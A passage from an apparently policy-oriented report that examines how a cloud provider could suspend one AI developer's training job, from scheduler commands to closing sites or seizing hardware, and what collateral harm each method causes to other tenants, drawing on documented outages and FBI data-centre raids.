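Tenants can also share hardware at a much finer scale. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric*, a design guide from a network equipment maker, distinguishes server isolation, where each server belongs to one tenant, from GPU isolation, where different tenants use different GPUs in the same server. Some software even lets several programs share a single GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Swap* describes loading several inference models onto one GPU, with each able to use all of the GPU's memory in turn, which suits models that receive only occasional requests.

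Frontier training uses whole servers. Shukla and colleagues explain that each part of a large training job fills nearly all of its GPU's memory, so there is no room for a second tenant. The job also keeps its GPUs busy almost constantly, which leaves little idle time to share. When Google Cloud simulated a training job across 65,000 virtual machines, it gave each part of the job its own machine.

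A provider can therefore stop a frontier training run server by server without touching other customers' programs. The developer's smaller jobs are harder to separate from other customers' work. If an order covers all the developer's computing, some of the developer's experiments or lightly used models may share a server, or even a GPU, with that work. The provider would then have to stop only the developer's programs and leave the server running.

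Whether a provider can stop one developer's job without interrupting others depends on the scheduler. Poolside, a developer of coding models, had this problem in its own pool, which handles jobs of up to about 10,000 chips. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company's first scheduler made room for important jobs by emptying entire servers, which sent unrelated jobs back to the queue to start again. Poolside replaced it with a scheduler that stops particular jobs and lets others on the same servers continue. The hardware had not changed, so the interruptions to unrelated jobs had come entirely from the software.

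### When other customers gain

In the example, the suspension releases 20,000 GPUs, or 480,000 GPU-hours a day. The other customers in the pool had been sharing 12,000 GPUs and could now share 32,000, more than two and a half times as many. The suspension could therefore benefit customers who had been waiting for GPUs.

Other customers gain only if the pool's rules let them use the freed GPUs. *DeepShare* (2026) examined a university cluster where 12 groups had fixed monthly quotas. Average use of the GPUs' computing power over one week was 19.8%, yet quota limits could still block jobs while GPUs sat idle. If the suspended developer had a fixed quota of 20,000 GPUs, those GPUs might also sit idle. Under Runway's rules, other customers could borrow them immediately.

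A commercial contract can act like a fixed quota. If the developer has reserved the GPUs and is still paying for them, the provider may be reluctant to rent them to anyone else. It could offer them on terms that let it take them back, which would suit short experiments and jobs that save their progress often. A business that moved a live service onto these GPUs would risk losing them at short notice if a court lifted the suspension.

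The changeover also reduces the gain. If it takes 20 to 30 minutes, as it did at Runway, the idle time across 20,000 GPUs adds up to about 6,700 to 10,000 GPU-hours.

It also matters where the freed GPUs are. RingStitch describes a common problem, fragmentation, in which a cluster has enough free chips in total for a job but no single rack has enough. Suppose the example pool consists of 72-GPU racks. If the suspended job was packed as tightly as possible, it filled 277 racks and used 56 GPUs in another. Stopping it would free those 277 complete racks, which the largest waiting jobs need. If the job was instead spread evenly across the whole pool, it used an average of 45 GPUs in each of about 444 racks, and stopping it would free the same number of GPUs but no complete racks.

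### Finding a scattered job

Scattered placement also makes the suspension itself riskier for other customers. Cutting power to every rack used by the tightly packed job would affect at most 16 GPUs belonging to other customers, all in the last rack. Doing the same for the evenly spread job would shut down the entire pool, including all 12,000 GPUs that other customers were using.

NVIDIA explains that an older method in the Slurm scheduler often spread a job across many network switches so that it could start sooner. The newer method treats each rack as a block and keeps jobs within one block where possible, because GPUs communicate much faster within a rack than between racks. Providers adopted the newer method for speed, but it should also make large jobs easier to find and stop cleanly.

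A scattered job is still easy to locate if the records are right, but Kafonek and Dorsey warn that sometimes they aren't. Runway's queueing software counts quotas, while a separate program places jobs on physical machines, and their records don't always match. Some programs, such as those engineers use for debugging, occupy GPUs without appearing in the quota count. A provider that relied only on the quota records could miss some of the developer's machines or select some that another customer was using.

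The correct list can also change while the provider is acting on it. Singularity could move a running job to another data centre without its owner noticing, and Microsoft now advertises similar flexibility at Fairwater. Automatic repair causes a related problem. Poolside's scheduler restarts a failed part of a job, preferably on the same server. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE AI/ML workload prioritization* describes hotswap, which moves a job to spare machines when one of the job's machines becomes unhealthy. If the pool is full, hotswap can preempt lower-priority work to make room.

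Suppose a provider began switching off the developer's servers without first notifying the scheduler. The scheduler could treat the shutdowns as hardware faults and look for replacement servers. Because the training run had a high priority, the scheduler might evict other customers' jobs to keep it running. The provider would then have harmed those customers without stopping the training. To prevent this, the provider has to put the job on hold before it shuts down any servers.

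## How can a provider cut off one customer, and what else does each method stop?

A provider has eight main ways to stop a developer's training job. Ordered from the narrowest effect on other customers to the broadest, they are stopping the job with a scheduler command, revoking the developer's credentials, suspending its account, blocking its network, powering off its servers remotely, opening the breakers of a row or hall, closing the site, and removing the hardware.

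The ranking would be different for the developer. Suspending an account can stop everything the developer runs in every region, because account controls, like scheduler commands, act on whatever the provider's records list under the customer's name. Opening one hall's breakers stops only the work inside that hall, but it does so for every customer using the hall.

### How often training jobs stop anyway

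Most of these methods end a job abruptly, which is routine for a large training run. For example, Meta's training job for its Llama 3 language model, which ran on about 16,000 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours on average. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classes 47 of these stops as planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the settings, and 419 as unexpected. Only three needed much human intervention, and the job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

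Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine a day. They expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, or about one every three days.

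Engineers also stop jobs deliberately. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that had 28 separate runs in ten days because of faults and restarts by engineers. Across all of ByteDance's language-model training, staff restarted jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months to change code or data.

One of Meta's recovery methods resembles a suspension. After a failure, the system stops the whole job, returns every GPU to the company's private cloud, and requests a restart, which can take up to five minutes. A provider carrying out a suspension order would stop the job and take back the GPUs, but would not restart the job.

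These figures are good evidence that a training job can survive a sudden stop, but weaker evidence about the effect on other customers, because Meta and ByteDance were running their own clusters and measured the time their jobs lost.

Newer training software can make a partial shutdown ineffective. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into several replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and its own share of the training data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. Meta keeps each replica within one building and places different replicas in different buildings. A provider that cut power to one building might therefore only slow such a job.

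### The scheduler and the developer's credentials

Stopping the job in the scheduler is the narrowest method. It affects no one else if the provider picks the right job and puts a hold on it. It uses the same software as preemption, which already clears thousands of machines within minutes, and the work can later resume from the latest checkpoint. This works only if the provider, not the developer, runs the scheduler.

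Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens with which the developer's staff and programs identify themselves. Revoking them takes minutes and stops the developer from renting more machines or restarting the job elsewhere. A job that is already running may continue until it next needs a revoked key to read data or save a checkpoint, because a program in a GPU's memory doesn't have to log in again to keep calculating. Revocation is therefore more useful alongside another method than as the only way of stopping training.

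Revocation can affect the developer's products if they use the same keys. It can affect all customers if staff make a mistake with a shared service's keys. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes such a mistake at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Engineers made an error while replacing the keys that R2, the company's storage service, used to reach its storage equipment. For 67 minutes, customers worldwide could not save anything to R2, and about 35% of attempts to read from it failed.

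### Suspending the account

Suspending an account disables everything the customer runs under it. The provider needs a complete list of the customer's accounts, because a large developer may hold separate ones for research and products. The work can resume if the provider keeps the data, but deletion is much harder to undo.

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost a large part of its computing this way by accident in May 2024. When Google staff set up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023, they left one field blank in an internal tool. The system treated the blank as a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. UniSuper received no warning, because Google's software sent warnings only when a customer had requested the deletion.

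No other customer lost service, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The deletion affected one of UniSuper's several private clouds, in one region, and no other Google Cloud service. Google had an interest in describing the failure as small, but its claim is specific enough that any other affected customer could have contradicted it.

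Online services for the fund's own members had been disrupted for a week when iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* appeared. The private cloud covered two zones (separate groups of data centres), but the deletion removed both halves. Backups in a different Google storage service survived and were important to the recovery, which took several days of round-the-clock work.

The UniSuper case is encouraging because the provider removed a whole customer environment without affecting anyone else's. But it only partly resembles the suspension of an AI cluster. UniSuper ran ordinary business software, and removing it would have barely changed the load on Google's networks or power supply. A frontier training job is far larger, so stopping one could change that load more.

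### When a suspension hits the wrong target

Of the known cases, Cloudflare's outage on 6 February 2025 most resembles an ordered suspension, because the provider was using its management tools against one customer. An employee was handling a complaint about a phishing site that kept its files in R2, and should have disabled only that site's storage. The tool also allowed the employee to disable the R2 gateway, which handles every customer's requests, and the employee did so by mistake.

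According to Cloudflare (2025), the employee disabled the gateway at 08:12 UTC, and by 08:14 every request to R2 was failing. Engineers found the cause at 08:42. Four minutes later they tried to turn the gateway back on, but the tool for doing that relied on R2 and was also unavailable. A team with deeper access had to step in, and service returned at 09:13, ending a 59-minute outage.

Other Cloudflare products failed too. Customers could not upload or play videos through its Stream service, and some lost part of their activity logs. Files already in R2 were safe because the employee had disabled only access to them.

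An employee was able to suspend one of Cloudflare's own accounts by mistake because the company had not marked them in a way that its abuse-handling tool could recognise. The suspension took full effect within two minutes and took an hour to reverse. Cloudflare then blocked such actions against internal accounts and began work on requiring a second person's approval for unusual actions.

An AI cluster has no exact equivalent of the R2 gateway, because GPUs exchange data directly and no single program handles every customer's training. An employee who chose the wrong entry in a scheduler would be more likely to stop one other customer's job than everyone's. Senior staff would presumably be involved, since a frontier developer is much more prominent than a phishing site. But they would be doing an unfamiliar task under pressure, whereas the Cloudflare employee was doing a routine one.

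### Blocking the network and switching off servers

A provider can block the developer's internet connection, the cluster network between its GPUs, or both. Blocking the internet connection would take the developer's public products offline but might not interrupt training, because a training job exchanges little data with the outside world. Blocking the cluster network stops training almost at once, but the provider has to do it at the ports that lead to the developer's servers, because switches further up also carry other customers' traffic.

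The programs may keep running for some time after the block. Wan and colleagues explain that when communication between GPUs hangs, a job can go without reporting an error until a timer in NVIDIA's communication software runs out, typically after 30 or 60 minutes. Until then, the job makes no progress but still occupies the machines. An official who checked only whether the programs were running could wrongly conclude that the block had failed.

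Servers in data centres usually contain a small separate computer that lets staff turn the server on or off remotely. A provider could use these computers to switch off thousands of servers within minutes, even if the developer's software was ignoring other commands. The provider would need an accurate list of servers and a working management network. Other customers would lose service only if they had programs on the same servers, which is unlikely in frontier training.

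Switching off every server at once loses more training progress than an ordinary failure. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead, partly because it spreads backup copies among the machines doing the training. Meta's replicas likewise recover by copying data from GPUs that are still running. If all the machines lose power together, any copy held only in their memory is lost. The developer then has to go back to an older checkpoint in separate storage. Wan and colleagues say many systems save these only every 30 minutes or every 100 steps.

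### Breakers and whole sites

Opening a circuit breaker cuts power to every server it feeds, including other customers' servers. The provider needs an accurate map of the wiring and either staff on site or remotely controlled switches. Each breaker acts instantly, but a large job occupies many rows of servers. At Microsoft's Atlanta site, which has roughly 700 GPUs per row, a job on 20,000 GPUs would fill about 29 rows if nothing else shared them. If the servers have batteries, staff must also disconnect the batteries from the servers, or the servers will keep running until the batteries are empty.

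The sudden loss of so much electrical load can also disturb equipment elsewhere. Work can resume from the last stored checkpoint once staff restore power and check the machines.

Closing a site means shutting off its grid supply, batteries and generators. An orderly closure would probably take hours, because staff would have to move or warn the other tenants. Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are an example of a shutdown without that preparation.

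On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates. According to AWS updates reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), the fire department shut off the power supply and the generators while it fought the fire. AWS had to wait for permission to turn them back on, so a public authority was in effect keeping the site closed for those hours.

AWS divides each region into availability zones so that customers can keep running when one zone fails. When one of the UAE region's three zones failed, this design mostly worked at first. The main storage service and programs in the other two zones kept running normally. But customers across the region had trouble assigning network addresses to their machines, and so many customers tried to move that new machines took longer to get.

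About 18 hours after the first strike, AWS confirmed that a second zone had lost power. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged zone, and many requests to the storage service failed. The console customers use to manage their machines was also disrupted, which made it harder to move their work elsewhere.

The effects soon reached people who had no dealings with AWS. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said a regional IT disruption had made its mobile app unavailable, according to The Stack, but it did not name AWS. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that lost its own website, also listed the transport app Careem, the delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa among the companies affected. All of them were quickly running again.

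Recovery of the sites themselves went much worse. At the end of April, Amazon still expected it to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in its Bahrain region, which had also lost more than one zone. Most customers had moved by then, using backups where they had them, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

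An ordered closure would leave the buildings and disks intact, so permanent data loss on this scale would be unlikely. The Gulf sites were also ordinary cloud zones shared by many customers. Closing Amazon's Indiana campus, where Anthropic is the only known user, would directly affect far fewer. The Gulf case is more relevant to an authority closing several sites at once. AWS had built its services to tolerate losing one zone, but not two, so the harm could grow much faster than the number of sites closed.

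### Removing the hardware

A provider can stop a training job without removing hardware, but an authority might still demand removal to preserve evidence or to make sure that the job can't restart. The best-documented examples of removal are two FBI operations against small hosting companies.

On 2 April 2009, FBI agents raided Core IP Networks, which rented out data centre space in Dallas, and apparently took every server there. About 50 businesses had equipment at the site. Miller (2009), in *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center*, reported that they included phone companies, and that in some parts of the country the raid had affected the service that tells emergency operators where a caller is. The FBI said it could take several days to restore the businesses' servers.

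One of the businesses, Liquid Motors, managed inventories for car dealers. Its duplicate servers were in the same facility, and agents took them along with the backup tapes. The company asked a court to order their return. Liquid Motors was not under investigation, but the court refused after an agent said that others might have used the equipment for fraud (Zetter, 2009, *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*).

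Core IP differs from an AI provider in that its owner was himself a suspect. A jury later convicted him of conspiracy to commit fraud and of destroying evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Convicted in Massive Cybercrime Conspiracy* (2011). The FBI could hardly have asked him to pick out the right servers. A government that trusted Microsoft or Oracle to carry out an order would have no similar reason to take everything.

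The DigitalOne case involved no such suspicion of the host. At 1:15 a.m. on 21 June 2011, agents entered a data centre in Reston, Virginia, looking for equipment that belonged to one of DigitalOne's clients. DigitalOne was based in Switzerland and had nobody at the site. It at first took the problem for a technical fault, and learned of the raid three hours later.

In *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (Kopytoff, 2011), DigitalOne's chief executive said the company had given the FBI enough information to locate the right servers. He suspected that the agents had mistaken an enclosure, a cabinet holding many thin servers, for a single server. Lockhart Steele, whose real estate and restaurant blogs went offline, said his servers happened to be kept with others involved in wrongdoing.

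DigitalOne first said that agents had taken three enclosures. It later told the founder of Instapaper, a reading service, that they had taken one, which held 16 servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). Even so, the websites of at least 120 companies were still down 35 hours after the raid, the chief executive told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*, 2011). Many of DigitalOne's clients were hosting companies, so one server could support a large number of businesses.

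The bookmarking site Pinboard lost its main database server in the raid. According to Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011), the site was offline for several hours and had reduced service for about four days. It lost no bookmarks, because a second server that the agents had not taken held a full copy. The FBI returned the main server after about a day.

An AI rack's 18 servers look like one machine, so they could cause the same confusion as DigitalOne's enclosure. But providers often rent these racks whole, so a targeted customer is less likely to share a rack with another customer than in 2011.

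A large training job also uses far more hardware. *FBI Defends Disruptive Raids on Texas Data Centers* (Zetter, 2009) reports that agents took about 220 servers from Crydon, another Texas data centre that the FBI raided during the Core IP investigation. A training job on 20,000 GPUs would occupy about 5,000 servers in 278 liquid-cooled racks. Removing them could take weeks, so the provider would have to stop the job another way first.

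### Wrong targets and shared components

At Cloudflare, Core IP and DigitalOne, other customers lost service because someone disabled or removed things those customers were using. There is no sign that anyone else was hurt because the intended target went offline. In the Gulf, the harm came instead from the loss of buildings and services that many tenants depended on.

The R2 failure allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of harm. Choosing the wrong target made all requests fail for 59 minutes. When the gateway came back, so many customers reconnected at once that they strained a shared database service, raising its error rate in North America by 0.09% for 23 minutes.

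These cases give a provider planning a suspension a strong reason to check the target carefully. They don't rule out disruption to the data centre, because the phishing site, the pension fund and the hosting company's client were all too small to disrupt one by shutting down. Tens of thousands of GPUs stopping together might cause disruption.

Mistakes also do more harm with the physical methods. A wrong entry in the scheduler stops one job, which can restart within minutes, but opening the wrong breaker stops a whole row, and a rack hauled away by mistake may be gone for days. The Cloudflare case is a partial exception because a software error affected every R2 customer, though Cloudflare could reverse it within the hour.

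The table below assumes the provider has chosen the right target. The speeds for blocking networks, switching off servers and opening breakers are estimates, because no published case covers a whole AI cluster.

| Method | What it needs | Likely speed | Can the work resume? | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the job in the scheduler | Control of the scheduler; a hold on the job | Seconds to minutes | Yes, from the latest checkpoint | Nothing |
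| Revoke credentials | A list of the developer's users and keys | Minutes, but a running job may continue for hours | Yes, once access returns | Developer's products that use the same keys |
| Suspend the account | A list of all the developer's accounts | Minutes | Yes, if the provider keeps the data | All the developer's products under the account, in every region |
| Block the network | A map of ports and switches | Progress stops in seconds; programs may take an hour to exit | Yes, usually from a checkpoint | Anyone behind the same blocked switch |
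| Power off servers remotely | A current server list; a working management network | Minutes | Yes, from a checkpoint in separate storage | Other programs on the same servers |
| Open a row's or hall's breakers | A wiring map; staff or remote switches; control of any batteries | Instant for each breaker; longer for a large job | Yes, after staff restore power and check the machines | Every tenant in the row or hall |
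| Close the site | Control of the grid supply, batteries and generators | Hours if orderly | Yes, if the equipment is undamaged | Every tenant at the site, and services elsewhere that rely on it |
| Remove the hardware | Workers, transport and usually a warrant | Hours for one enclosure; perhaps weeks for a cluster | Only on returned or replacement machines, if a checkpoint survives | Everyone with programs or data on the hardware |

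## Can the effects spread through shared networks, storage and management software?

Ending a large job is more likely to help other customers on the cluster network than to harm them. Storage is riskier, mainly because the provider may block or delete data that other customers use. The control plane is the riskiest, because one error there can affect customers worldwide, and suspending a very large account requires many changes through it in a short time.

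### How providers separate tenants on a network

The GPUs in a training job exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without going through that machine's operating system. This saves time but bypasses the operating system's usual controls on which programs may communicate. For example, *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) notes that the network rules in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, apply to ordinary internet traffic but not to RDMA. Without extra measures, two tenants' programs on one server would share the same access to the fast network.

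Providers therefore rely on network cards and switches to keep tenants apart, usually by giving each tenant a numbered virtual network. The equipment delivers data only between machines on the same virtual network. VXLAN, a common system of this kind, allows up to 16 million virtual networks, compared with 4,096 under the older VLAN system, according to *ScaleAcross* (2026), a paper on training across several data centres.

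*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) explains that a program on Slingshot, a network used in several large supercomputers, needs permission to open a connection but not to send data over it afterwards. A provider that only withdrew the developer's permission might therefore leave a running job's connections open. To stop the job from sending data, the provider would also have to end the programs or change the switch settings.

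A hurried change to these settings could harm other tenants without interrupting their service. Anyone with a valid RDMA key and the right memory address can read or overwrite the data there. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) lists configuration mistakes and leaked keys among the ways one tenant could read or corrupt another's data.

### How much training jobs slow one another

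Tenants on separate virtual networks may still share the same cables. Data leaving a rack travels over a limited number of uplinks to switches higher in the network. To save money, providers often install less uplink capacity than the servers could use, which engineers call oversubscription. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) explains that a job spread over several racks, in a common communication pattern, sends one main stream of data out of each rack. A rack with two uplinks can serve two such jobs at full speed, but a third has to share an uplink.

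Zabreyko and colleagues cite a report from the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba that congestion slowed up to 36.1% of training jobs. They also simulated a cluster of 1,024 GPUs whose uplinks could carry only a quarter of the servers' possible traffic. Jobs ran 26% slower on average, even with software designed to route their traffic around one another.

Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, measured contention on four European supercomputers. They reserved parts of each, including 2,400 GPUs on JUPITER in Germany and 1,860 on Leonardo in Italy. They ran mixtures of small and large training jobs side by side and compared each job's speed with its speed when it ran alone. They also repeated jobs through the normal queue, while other users' work was running. In all, they ran more than 450 experiments.

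The slowdown depended heavily on where the scheduler placed a job. On JUPITER, jobs whose GPUs were all under one switch mostly slowed by 15% or less. A job on 224 GPUs spread across several large groups of racks slowed by about 15% on average, but by only 5% when its servers were in sets of four under the same switch. On Leonardo, one kind of job on about 1,000 GPUs slowed by as much as 65% on average when the scheduler scattered it across more than ten groups, but did not slow down when it stayed within three. Inside a 72-GPU NVIDIA rack, jobs almost always slowed one another by less than 1.5%.

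These figures probably overstate the contention in real training. The test jobs sent real messages between GPUs but replaced the calculations with timed pauses. In one comparison, ordinary training software took about 2.5 times as long as the imitation, so real jobs may spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Some eight-GPU jobs seemed to slow by a factor of more than 20, but Raffi and colleagues suspect that unstable communication software caused much of that variation.

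Other estimates are higher. *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling* (2026) finds that contention lengthens training by 33% on average and up to 114%. *Isolated Scheduling for Distributed Training Tasks in GPU Clusters* (2023) reports that two competing streams can cut a job's speed by about 60% in extreme cases.

When a job stops, other jobs that it was slowing can speed up. For example, another customer's job might spend 60% of each training step calculating and 40% waiting for data over a link that it shares equally with the suspended job. Once it has the link to itself, the data arrives twice as fast, so the step takes 60% + 20% = 80% of its previous time and training runs 25% faster. The gain would be smaller on a network with plenty of capacity, like the one OpenAI and Microsoft designed, because there would be less contention to begin with.

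A sudden stop doesn't itself appear to disrupt other jobs. In Raffi and colleagues' experiments, jobs repeatedly ended and restarted while others ran beside them, but the researchers did not separately measure what happened at those moments. The jobs were also much smaller than a frontier training run.

### Cutting links and routes

Disabling ports or routes changes the network, unlike ending a job. In OpenAI and Microsoft's design, each GPU can have eight links to different switches, so isolating 20,000 GPUs at their ports could mean disabling 160,000 links. Monitoring software might treat this as a huge equipment failure, and engineers could miss a real fault among the alarms.

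Staff can also disconnect the wrong equipment. On 18 July 2025, Google staff replacing hardware in one of its eastern US regions disconnected the switch that was serving the control plane. Customers had delays and errors for up to 1 hour 57 minutes, according to Google's report, which the outage-tracking site Pingoru reproduces in *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

Blocking a developer's internet connection may involve withdrawing routes, the published directions that networks use to find each block of internet addresses. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the routes of customers who use their own addresses on its network. A clean-up program meant to remove only unused blocks treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers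 intervened, and the outage lasted six hours (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

### When Google stopped its own network controllers

On 2 June 2019, Google maintenance software that was meant to stop jobs at one site disrupted the company's network across much of the Americas. The jobs included the programs that control the network, and a bug let the software stop them at other sites at the same time (Google Cloud, 2019).

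The network ran normally for several minutes without its controllers. Then the routes between some sites disappeared, and traffic crowded onto the remaining links. Engineers received an alert within two minutes but needed more than an hour to find the cause, partly because their repair tools relied on the same congested network. Some engineers had to travel to secure facilities built for such emergencies. The shutdown had also destroyed the controllers' configuration data, which engineers had to rebuild before they could restore the network.

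The congestion lasted between 3 hours 19 minutes and 4 hours 25 minutes, depending on the region. Rented machines in four regions were unreachable for the whole incident. In one western US region, 96.2% of requests to Google's storage service failed. YouTube and Google's office software also had problems.

This outage began with a command to stop jobs, which a suspension would also use. If the provider selects jobs by customer name, the command should not stop the provider's own network controllers, but it might if the provider selects everything in a building or cluster. An order to halt all computing at a site could therefore affect far more people, including customers whose machines are at other sites, than an order to halt one developer's work there.

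### Storage

The effect on storage depends on whether the developer has a private file system or accounts in a shared service. A private file system runs on machines and drives that the provider reserves for one customer, so a surge or shutdown there should affect no one else unless the data travels over a shared network. In a shared service, such as the Azure storage at Fairwater, the same drives may hold many customers' data.

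A final 28-terabyte checkpoint should not overload shared storage, because the training job has been saving checkpoints of that size all along. But an order might cover all the developer's jobs, which normally save at different times. Ten such jobs saving at once would write 280 terabytes. Even at 1 terabyte per second, that would take nearly five minutes, during which other customers' reads and writes could be slow. The provider could avoid most of this slowdown by stopping the jobs a few minutes apart.

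A provider can stop a training run by immediately closing the developer's storage accounts, without deleting any data. Leaving the data in place also preserves evidence and makes a mistake easier to reverse. Deleting it would be a much bigger task, because a thousand checkpoints would take up 28 petabytes and the service would have to find and free that space across a very large number of drives.

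Closing an account can still harm other customers if they use the data in it. Microsoft made a similar mistake on 2 February 2026, according to its *Azure status history* (2026). An automated security process was turning off anonymous access to storage accounts that Microsoft manages. Some of those accounts were open on purpose so that customers' rented machines could download add-on software from them. The process blocked these too because of a fault in the data used to select accounts.

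For about six and a half hours, customers in many regions had trouble creating machines or adding more. Automated jobs on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, timed out waiting for machines. The recovery then caused a separate problem in two US regions. Until 06:05 UTC the next morning, some customers there could not manage their resources or get the credentials their programs needed.

Microsoft was blocking access to a list of storage accounts, as a provider would in a suspension, although it was not suspending a customer. An AI developer's accounts might also hold files that other customers' programs download, such as published models, datasets or software packages.

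Shutting down the storage machines themselves would be worse. Five days later, a Microsoft data centre in the western United States lost power. Staff restored electricity to all the equipment in about three and a half hours, but two of the six affected storage units needed manual repair, so servers that relied on them could not finish starting. Storage recovery took until 19:05 UTC, more than seven hours after the power was back, and the last servers recovered at 23:30. A provider that turned off a shared storage building along with the developer's GPUs could cause similar delays for other tenants.

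### How one faulty record can stop unrelated customers

Many customers' requests to the control plane go through the same programs, which read from the same databases. If one bad record crashes a program, that program can't process anyone's requests. If the database has copied the record to every region, the program can crash in all of them.

A failure in shared management software spread across Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an incident page from Ventrata, whose checkout and payments had problems that day, reproduces Google's full report. The software, Service Control, checks quotas and policies, and Google had added a new quota check to it on 29 May. Google installed the update one region at a time as a precaution, but the new code did not run until a policy required it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide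 within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large US region because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. Google's status page also failed, so the company didn't post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

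Google Workspace (2025) reported that the outage lasted three hours. It listed more than 70 affected Google Cloud products, including identity management, storage and access to the Gemini AI models, and ten affected Workspace products, including Gmail and Google Meet.

Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 lasted much longer. It began when two copies of the same program interfered with each other, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The program maintains the list of internet addresses used to reach DynamoDB, a database service, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. One copy was running slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses, so neither customers nor Amazon's own services could connect to it.

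The incident lasted about 14 and a half hours, but engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in under three. Most of the remaining delay came from the software that manages Amazon's physical servers. It checks in with every server every few minutes and needs DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB returned, the software had so many servers to re-register that its attempts expired before they finished. New attempts then joined the queue, and the software entered a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the software.

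Customers in the region could not reliably start new machines until late the next morning. The outage also disrupted Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, and Amazon Connect, which companies use for call centres. Some callers heard busy tones or silence. Some customers in other regions could not sign in or query their databases because those functions relied on systems in Virginia.

In both outages, machines that customers had already started kept running, so other customers' training jobs could survive a similar failure for a while. But the Llama 3 training job stopped every 2.8 hours on average, so a job like it would stop about five times in 14 and a half hours. It could restart on its existing servers or on spares it already held, but would have to wait if it needed a new machine.

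### Would suspending an account cause such a failure?

These outages show that a control plane failure can affect a very large number of customers, but not that suspending an account is likely to cause one. Providers routinely suspend accounts for unpaid bills, fraud and abuse, and none of these Google, Amazon or Microsoft outages began that way. The public record is also skewed, because providers publish detailed reports when something goes wrong and have no reason to publish one when a suspension goes smoothly. The Cloudflare R2 outage did begin with an attempted suspension, but it happened because an employee chose the wrong target.

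Suspending a frontier developer's account involves far more servers than suspending an ordinary customer's, which might involve a few dozen. If the developer has 200,000 GPUs, with four in each server, the provider has to stop 50,000 servers. If the control plane has to change each server's status, remove its network settings and detach its disks, it must make 150,000 changes.

Such changes piled up during Amazon's outage. After the server-management software recovered, another system had to update the network settings for all the machines that had started or stopped in the meantime. The backlog was so large that new machines started without working network connections, and the delays continued for more than four hours.

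Too many routine operations at once can also start an outage. Microsoft had paused updates to its network gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure. When the pause ended, many gateways updated and restarted within a short period, according to a September entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). They all requested their settings from shared control-plane services, which could not keep up. Beginning on 30 September 2026, customers in 33 regions had intermittent trouble managing their network services. The problem moved from region to region over nearly six hours, and some customers temporarily lost their connections.

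Recovering from an overload can take much longer than the overload itself. On 31 October 2019, Google's network-management software accumulated a backlog of requests to create, change and delete network settings, and automatic retries made it worse. Google Cloud (2019) reported about four hours of errors, but some customers' projects could not accept further changes until engineers finished clearing them by hand on 2 November.

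In both the Azure and Google cases, an earlier software change had already slowed the control plane, so a surge of requests may not be enough to cause an outage by itself. Microsoft's much larger outage in November 2026, which lasted more than 24 hours, also had several causes. Haranas lists a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and a shortage of server capacity from an unrelated problem. Whether suspending a huge account causes an outage could therefore depend on the condition of the provider's systems at the time.

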